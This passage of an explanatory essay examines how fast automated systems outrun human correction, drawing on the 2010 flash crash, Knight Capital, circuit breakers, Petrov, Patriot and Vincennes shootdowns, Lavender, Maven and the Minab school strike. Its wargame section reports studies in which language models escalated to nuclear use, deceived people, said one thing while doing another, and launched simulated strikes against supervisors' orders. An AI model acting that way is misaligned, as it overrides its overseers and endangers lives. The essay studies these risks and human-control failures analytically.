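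Wiener argued that machines could act too quickly for people to correct them, even if correction might be possible in theory. Many people at the time thought that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, and so would always be open to human correction. Wiener replied that a machine could finish its task long before anyone understood how it was doing it, and by then criticism would be too late. Because people are slow, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before the brakes can stop the car.

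An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but the patient can't stand, because the brain gets no feedback about the body's position. The problem can arise even when the machine is slow by human standards. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory makes as many bottles as it can, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that production should have stopped.

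The argument can be put as a condition. People can prevent a disaster only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

This condition doesn't include the machine's goals. A faster machine reduces the right-hand side, while the left-hand side depends on human nerves and on how well people have prepared.

### How fast is automated trading?

Financial markets are the best place to study this, because trading is very fast and recorded in detail. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, note that even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about a second to notice a signal and physically react to it. At the time, one company was launching a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 billionths of a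 second, and another was laying a transatlantic cable to save 5 milliseconds.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studies races between firms to trade at a price that is about to go out of date. In the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, there was about one race per minute for each company's shares. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. At least 65,000 races of that length could take place one after another in the roughly 0.65 seconds a chess grandmaster takes to notice a checkmate.

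Only the fastest firm wins such a race, so each has to speed up when its rivals do. The same pressure led the two firms with website agents to drop their reviewers. Nobody can approve or veto these trades one at a time, but people can set limits beforehand and deal with the results afterwards.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets, took almost five months to publish an explanation. *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reproduces their summary.

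The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. Waiting offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. Then a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
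| 2:32 pm | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had bought some of the contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
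| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The company had told the program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

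The rule was based on the assumption that high volume means plenty of buyers. But much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency firms, which trade enormous quantities and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute. The program's target for the next minute is to sell 900. If the trading firms then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, although no new buyers have appeared. The firms now have more contracts to get rid of, so the volume rises again. In the 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

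During the five-second halt, some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. The fund company's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, kept running and sold most of the rest while prices were rising. So the size of the order can't fully explain the crash, since the market absorbed the larger part of it once buyers returned.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the data was wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel recent trades, and whether they had missed news of something terrible. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume was almost ten times the usual level, and they could keep up in only a few shares.

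With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post only because the rules require them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the earlier price.

The exchange's pause helped because it stopped everyone in the E-Mini market at the same moment. The firms paused separately, which made the second crisis worse, because each firm that stopped withdrew its offers and everyone else had to trade without them.

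None of the programs was trying to cause a crash. The fund company's program was barely goal-directed and did exactly what its owner had told it to do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety engineering method that looks for this kind of danger, where every part of a system works as intended but the combination is still hazardous. Such accidents can be very hard to explain. When US government bond prices swung violently on 15 October 2014, the official investigation found no single clear cause, according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*.

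But the loss of control in 2010 was short. The main indices closed about 3% down, higher than they were when the crash started. The programs had no goals, so they did nothing to prolong the crisis, and people recovered control as soon as they had caught up.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, staff at the broker Knight Capital had much longer to react and still couldn't limit the damage. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

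Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but didn't delete it. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

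In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. The software was supposed to replace the old function on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the signal correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it and kept sending orders.

Given 212 small orders to fill, that server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

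The first warnings were 97 emails that Knight's system sent staff from about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before trading began. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. But the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm when a position exceeded it, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

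They therefore tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This made things much worse, because those servers began to run Power Peg too.

Staff noticed the problem early but spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it, so their reflexes mattered little. Knight could have avoided that delay with an automatic limit. The account where the trades accumulated was supposed to hold no more than $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when it held more. If the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions had built up at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. A program could have halted the router at that point without any information about Power Peg or the missing server.

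If the agency view is right, people will correct a faulty system that doesn't resist. Knight's staff did correct theirs, and most of the loss fell on Knight. But the same delay would matter far more if the system were doing irreversible harm at a similar rate.

### Price swings that nobody can follow

Some market events end before a person could notice them. Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction. They found 18,520, and published a later version of the work as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). One crash lasted 25 milliseconds. Shorter events were more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

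The statistical pattern of the events also changed at durations below about a second. Johnson and colleagues think this is where people can no longer take part and only machines are trading. They think the pattern changes because many machines use the same strategies, since a program that has to act in milliseconds can't consider much information. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price movements, which allows about 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. If *m* is 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and 100 traders will mostly use different ones. If *m* is 3, there are only 16, and each is shared by about six traders on average.

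Prices jump when traders use the same strategy. If 100 traders independently decide whether to buy or sell one share, most of their orders cancel out, typically leaving an imbalance of about √100, or 10, shares. If they use the same strategy, they all buy or all sell, and the imbalance is 100 shares.

Later research casts doubt on this explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that in at least 60% of such events, a single order caused most of the price change. A person could have placed that order, and the price change doesn't require programs to react to each other. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, examined 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on one day, when traders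 who had bet against certain stocks rushed to buy them back. Events were most common just after the main trading session opened and just after it closed, when there are few waiting orders. The gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened first. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a brief shortage of waiting orders, which either people or machines could set off.

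Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. The crisis of 2008 may have caused these events rather than resulted from them, because Braun and colleagues found that large orders are more common in a financial crisis. Johnson and colleagues suggested a more alarming link, comparing the events to the tiny cracks that appear in an aircraft's body before part of it breaks off. Whatever the cause, nobody could have intervened during one of these events, although there is little sign that they did lasting harm on their own.

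More capable AI could make crowding a problem at slower speeds too. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The first danger is a version of what Johnson and colleagues describe and doesn't require a model that plans. The second requires something closer to agency, because the model would have to choose actions for their effect on the whole market.

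### Why do circuit breakers work?

The five-second halt in 2010 was a circuit breaker, a preset rule that halts an automated system without waiting for a human decision. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, explains that the exchange designed it to interrupt cascades of "stop-loss" orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Suppose three investors have stop-loss orders at $95, $94 and $93. If there are few buyers, the first sale can push the price down to $94, which triggers the second sale, and so on. During the pause, the exchange accepts new orders and matches them with the waiting ones, so buyers have a chance to arrive before the next sale.

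CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with ending the crash. It has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is striking. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. The SEC then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. Under the June 2010 rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), if a share's price changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every US market for five minutes.

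Markets are unusually well suited to coordinated halts because all trades go through exchanges that answer to the same regulators, so one authority can stop everyone. A trader doesn't have to trust rivals to stop, because the exchange's computer won't accept anyone's trades. The firms' separate pauses showed how important it is for everyone to stop together.

Investors also usually lose little when a pause stops them from selling for five seconds, or even five minutes, so the exchange can set a sensitive trigger and tolerate some false alarms. The same rule would be much harder to use for an aircraft's autopilot, since the aircraft can't stop in the air while the pilots look into the problem.

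Finally, exchanges can cancel trades. The people who sold shares for a penny in 2010 got them back. Exchanges don't cancel every mistaken trade, as Knight's loss shows, because that would be unfair to the people on the other side. Still, financial losses are easier to reverse than almost any other damage a machine can do.

Even in markets, a circuit breaker only gives people time to react. It worked in 2010 because some people thought the shares were worth more and were willing to buy them. If prices had been falling because of real and terrible news, a five-second pause would have done little, and the advisory committee worried about that possibility. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts.

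### Could there be a flash war?

A "flash war" is a conflict that automated military systems start or escalate by reacting to each other before commanders can intervene. Suppose two navies are patrolling the same strait. A drone from the first navy comes too close, and the second navy's defence system jams its signal. Because jamming often comes before an attack, the first navy's software has a rule to switch on its missile radars when jammed, and it does so. The second navy's software has a rule to destroy missile radars before they can guide a missile. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and neither government has decided to fight.

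Gizmodo reported that Johnson had a similar worry about cyberwarfare, where rival programs could interact much as trading programs do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI could create new ways for conflicts to escalate. They point to a US programme to connect all the armed forces' sensors and commanders, in which AI is to analyse information with increasing speed and autonomy. One of the programme's five lines of work is to integrate it with nuclear command and communications.

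The conditions that make circuit breakers work are missing between hostile armed forces. No authority can halt both sides the way an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike after it has killed people. If one side pauses alone, it may lose ships it could have saved. Each side therefore has a reason to keep going unless it can see that the other has stopped, since a message asking for a pause might be a trick.

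The comparison with markets has weaknesses. Trading programs interact thousands of times a second in the same place, while military systems seldom interact directly, and ships and aircraft move far more slowly than orders to buy shares. After the first exchange of fire, each government would still have to decide whether to continue, and both might prefer to call it an accident. Cyberattacks fit the comparison better because they can spread at the speed of software. No flash war has happened so far, so it is hard to estimate how likely one is. The most plausible danger is that machines create a crisis in seconds and frightened people then make it worse.

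Governments can make such a crisis easier to stop by making it safer to wait. Fujimoto and Benz describe a precedent from the Cold War, when nuclear states adopted a policy of secure second strike, which means being able to retaliate even after an enemy attacks first. A leader whose missiles would all be destroyed in their silos has to decide within minutes of a warning, but one with missiles on hidden submarines can wait to find out whether the warning is true. Rules for conventional forces could also make waiting safer, for example by keeping automated weapons a certain distance apart or by letting software jam a drone but not fire on it. Some governments have also promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but those people may still depend on warnings from much faster machines.

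### Petrov and the five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

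Petrov had reasons to doubt the machine. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Radars on the ground showed nothing, though they couldn't have detected missiles so early in their flight. He therefore had to weigh a high-confidence warning from a machine against weaker evidence that it was wrong, which people with automation bias do badly.

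Petrov could use knowledge that nobody had put into the warning system, such as what a sensible first strike would look like, but only because he had a few minutes. If the Soviet Union had connected the satellites directly to its missiles, as a trading firm connects price data to its orders, his doubts would have made no difference. His decision may not have prevented a nuclear war, since he couldn't launch anything himself and his superiors might have waited for the radars or reached the same conclusion. Another officer might also have passed the warning on, so the case doesn't show that a human in the loop is reliable.

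An AI might also treat a sensor reading as doubtful, if its designers gave it enough information and trained it to do so. It might even do this better than a tired officer. Researchers have begun to test whether an AI would show the same restraint as a human officer in a crisis.

### Wargames with language models

Wiener foresaw a difficulty with such tests. He thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train the machines on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the games' scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

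Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues tested language models in such a game. Rivera's team told each of several AI agents to make military and foreign policy decisions for an imaginary country. The countries differed in military strength, and only some had nuclear weapons. The agents could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks, invade, or use nuclear weapons. A separate language model described the consequences of their choices, and the agents then chose again.

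All five models the researchers tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, initially escalated by a statistically significant amount. Some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. The models chose peaceful actions more often than hostile ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. With nuclear weapons, the occasional failures matter most. A model that behaves well in 99% of crises would have about a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50 crises (1 − 0.99^50).

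Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. According to Fujimoto and Benz, models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, and better reasoning didn't reduce the problem. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. This result concerns agency more than speed, because a model that disobeys an order to hold fire would be dangerous even if its commander had plenty of time to react.

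In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models often said one thing and did another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions.

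We can't infer from these results how often an AI would start a real war. A model asked to play a leader in a nuclear crisis may imitate the many novels and films in its training data where the crisis gets worse. It may also recognise that it is in a game and that nobody will die. The results also depend on the scenario and the list of possible actions. A game that begins with two nuclear powers on the edge of war will produce more nuclear strikes than one that begins with a trade dispute. And without a group of human players in the same games, it isn't clear that the models were more aggressive than people would have been, since people also sometimes use weapons in wargames that they would hesitate to use in real life.

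Rivera's and Payne's results differ, which is another reason for caution. Nuclear strikes were rare in Rivera's games and occurred in almost all of Payne's, but the games differed in so many ways that the newer models' characters can't be the only explanation. The experiments do show that several companies' models, trained to be helpful and harmless in conversation, will choose nuclear weapons in some simulated settings. An armed force would therefore need much better evidence before trusting a model to show restraint.

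None of these experiments let machines act at the speed of a trading program, but Payne's games did vary the time pressure. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Armed forces are more likely to use such models as advisers than to let them launch missiles. If deadlines affect the models' advice in the same way, an officer in Petrov's position would get more aggressive advice as the time to question it got shorter.

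## Who decides when a weapon is automated?

Petrov doubted the satellites partly because he had evidence that didn't come from them. Someone who approves an attack today may see only what a machine has selected, and may have little time to look at it. A person can therefore give the final order even though machines have largely determined who dies.

### From finding a target to attacking it

Armed forces find a possible target, identify it, approve the attack, carry it out and, ideally, check what they hit. Suppose a drone films a walled compound in enemy territory. Analysts once had to watch hours of video to find such a place, but software can now search video, satellite images and intercepted signals for anything that looks military. To identify the compound, analysts compare it with records of what the buildings are for, which a program can gather on one screen. A commander then weighs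 the attack's military value against the civilians it might kill, often with a lawyer's advice, and chooses a weapon. If the commander chooses a cruise missile, it steers itself to the target, as such missiles have done for decades.

Machines now also help to prepare the approval. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on a program called Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose the weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have built programs that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose complete "kill chains", the military term for this series of steps.

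The table distinguishes three kinds of system by what the machine does and what happens if nobody intervenes.

| System | What the machine does | If nobody intervenes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Proposes targets, and sometimes weapons | No attack takes place | Maven |
| Supervised weapon | Selects and attacks targets while a person watches | The attack goes ahead | A Patriot air defence battery in automatic mode |
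| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets on its own after launch | The attack goes ahead | Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for radars and dives on them |

None of these systems needs goals of its own. The Harpy follows a rule about which radio signals to dive towards. A program that ranks targets by a score is weakly goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, but officers choose what the score measures, and the program has no reason to prolong a war or resist a shutdown. A system can also change category in a moment, since a Patriot crew can switch from approving each shot to supervising an automatic system with the same radar, software and missiles.

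### The Patriot batteries in 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computers classify them. MIT Technology Review explains that the crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen. The battery also sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones should answer automatically.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning from a mission. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought it was heading for them. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that they had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found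 that the battery's crew had followed the existing rules. About ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found problems well beyond one transponder. The friend-or-foe signals had performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Batteries received so little information from other radars and aircraft that they could be "very much alone". They also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

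That training suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas the Patriots were defending, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, those flights would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be about friendly aircraft. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, more than 99% of the same software's alarms would have been correct. How far a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on the numbers of missiles and friendly flights as well as on the software.

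The crews had good reason to be suspicious. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, pointed out that the allies controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there had to be American or British. But a crew that had a minute to act and seemed to be under attack would have struggled to reason this way.

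It is not even clear that anyone decided to fire at the F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The officer meant to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order was in effect that decision, and the system fired when the launchers became ready.

Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

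### The crew that misread correct data

More human control would not have prevented the worst accident of this kind. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigators later examined recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, one of the most advanced of its time. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. But the crew had come to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some of them told the captain it was descending towards the ship. He had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people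 to distort what they saw.

The displays made this mistake easier because they gave the aircraft's altitude as a number, so someone had to compare several readings to tell whether it was climbing. A simple program that announced "climbing" could have alerted the crew to their mistake. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) notes that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, at a time when there was almost no AI.

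The Patriot crews needed to doubt their computers more. A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the airliner, because the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their computers.

### Claims about Lavender

The Patriot and Vincennes crews were defending themselves against what seemed to be an imminent attack. An army choosing whom to attack usually has more time to decide, unless it wants to attack many people quickly.

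In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, on a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then allowed its widespread use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said that commanders had at times accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

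The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Much of this remains unproven because the officers were anonymous and outsiders haven't been able to inspect the system. The most important disagreement is about what analysts did after they received a name, which can't be resolved by describing the software.

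If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours (37,000 × 20 seconds), or roughly five working weeks. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. According to Abraham's sources, they included police officers, relatives of militants, and people using phones that had once belonged to a militant. Checking that the target was a man would have caught hardly any of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly listed were presumably men too.

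### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. It also works with general-purpose language models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

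A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but someone may have spent longer approving each target, because many teams can work at once. If the teams divide the targets equally, 20 teams have about 29 minutes for each target and 100 teams have almost two and a half hours. The number of teams isn't public. Planners can also prepare targets for the first day of a war months ahead, so the rate of attack alone is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked them.

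*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and that the pace left less time for extra confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small".

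### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The school was fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall had separated them since between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

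The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

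Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. In March, two of them told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States hit the school. According to later accounts that Torpey summarises, American databases still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had spotted changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, although it is unclear why.

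Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. This is compatible with much of what the officials said. They blamed staff for relying on Maven to do a check that, by Palantir's account, was the government's job. If both accounts are right, the software worked as intended and nobody did the check.

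Few of the specialists most likely to have made it remained. Torpey reports that the Defense Department had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90% in recent years, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school before the attack.

In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but it wouldn't explain much, because the record listed the school as a military facility, so the person would have been deciding whether to attack one.

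Outdated records caused such mistakes before AI. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said its databases still had the embassy at an old address. Faster targeting multiplies such errors. If 1% of records are badly out of date, a list of 50 targets has about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a list of 1,000 will contain about ten. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that an AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

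Even an ordinary chatbot can contribute to a military mistake. In another case Torpey describes, a special operations analyst used a chatbot whose output wrongly stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. The chatbot could not have sent them there, but the analyst's belief in its output could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

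### The case for automation

Some attacks happen too fast for a person to approve each shot. Suppose 60 drones reach a ship within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve 12 shots, and the other 48 drones get through. Automatic defence is also easier to justify than automatic attack, because a ship's defences can be limited to objects flying straight at it. The Patriots did well at intercepting missiles, the job they were designed for. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among allied forces. The Board also accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

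Automation might also reduce mistakes. A computer doesn't panic, and it can compare every target with maps, websites and recent satellite images, which overworked analysts may not do. After Minab, Palantir added features to Maven that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some. Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If these checks work, they could prevent another attack like the one on the school. Lewis said that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

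But a lower error rate may still lead to more deaths. If automation halves the share of attacks that hit the wrong target but leads to ten times as many attacks, five times as many will hit the wrong target. So whether automation saves civilians depends partly on whether commanders use it to check the same number of targets more carefully or to attack more targets. The admiral in charge of the Iran campaign reportedly said in July that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets.

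### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Jamming is another reason to automate. In Ukraine, both sides block the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots, often as a drone nears its target. One remedy is to let the pilot choose a vehicle on the screen and have software steer the drone the rest of the way. The pilot still selects the target, but may be unable to call off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

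Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are rough, but such a large gain would explain why armies want the technology. Bondar said Ukraine was still working towards full autonomy, and that people generally still chose the targets.

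In October 2023, the developers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told *New Scientist* that it had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without human oversight. They said its software could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. Such claims are difficult to verify because a video of a drone hitting a tank looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the tank. Manufacturers also have a reason to exaggerate their products' abilities, and armies may prefer not to discuss them.

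Engineers can sometimes overcome jamming by protecting the pilot's connection to the drone instead of automating the drone. Both sides use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. Radio jamming can't block the signal in the fibre, so the pilot can stay in control until impact. However, the fibre adds weight and can break or tangle.

### Does the person who approves a target decide anything?

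One way to tell whether the person approving a strike decides who dies is to ask whether they would have refused if the target had been wrong. If they would have approved it either way, their approval made no difference. By this test, an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a suspected militant is a man decides only whether to spare women. Whoever approved the attack in Minab would presumably have rejected a target labelled "school", but the label was outdated, so they never faced that choice.

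This test doesn't require the final approver to check every building on a list personally. Commanders have always relied on other people's work, and they can reasonably do so if someone else in the chain has had the time and information to check. If the officials' accounts of Minab are right, the analyst who noticed the changes had no part in the decision, and the people who did were unaware of the changes. Automation bias may have made this gap harder to notice, because staff thought Maven was doing the checking.

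An approver without enough time could also refuse to approve anything, which would be a real decision. But an officer who refused every doubtful target would soon delay an operation that senior commanders had ordered to go fast.

The people who clearly did decide had more time. They chose how many targets to attack in a day, how much error to accept, how many specialists to employ, and whether to put a missile battery in automatic mode. Blaming only the person who gave the last approval would understate the responsibility of the people who made those choices. It would also do little to prevent the next mistake, since a different officer with the same 20 seconds would probably do no better.

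Commanders can therefore keep considerable control over a weapon without approving each shot, by limiting where it operates, what it may attack and how fast. They did this in 2003 when they took the Patriots out of automatic mode. They could take that risk because Iraq fired so few missiles. Under a heavy attack, the same order might have left their own troops undefended, so commanders could have had the authority to give it but been unable to do so in practice.

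## Could people lose control if no AI sought power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could come to depend on AI much as an army under heavy missile attack depends on its automatic defences. People would lose influence because companies, governments and cultures no longer needed them, even if no AI sought power or disobeyed its owners.

The argument has six claims:

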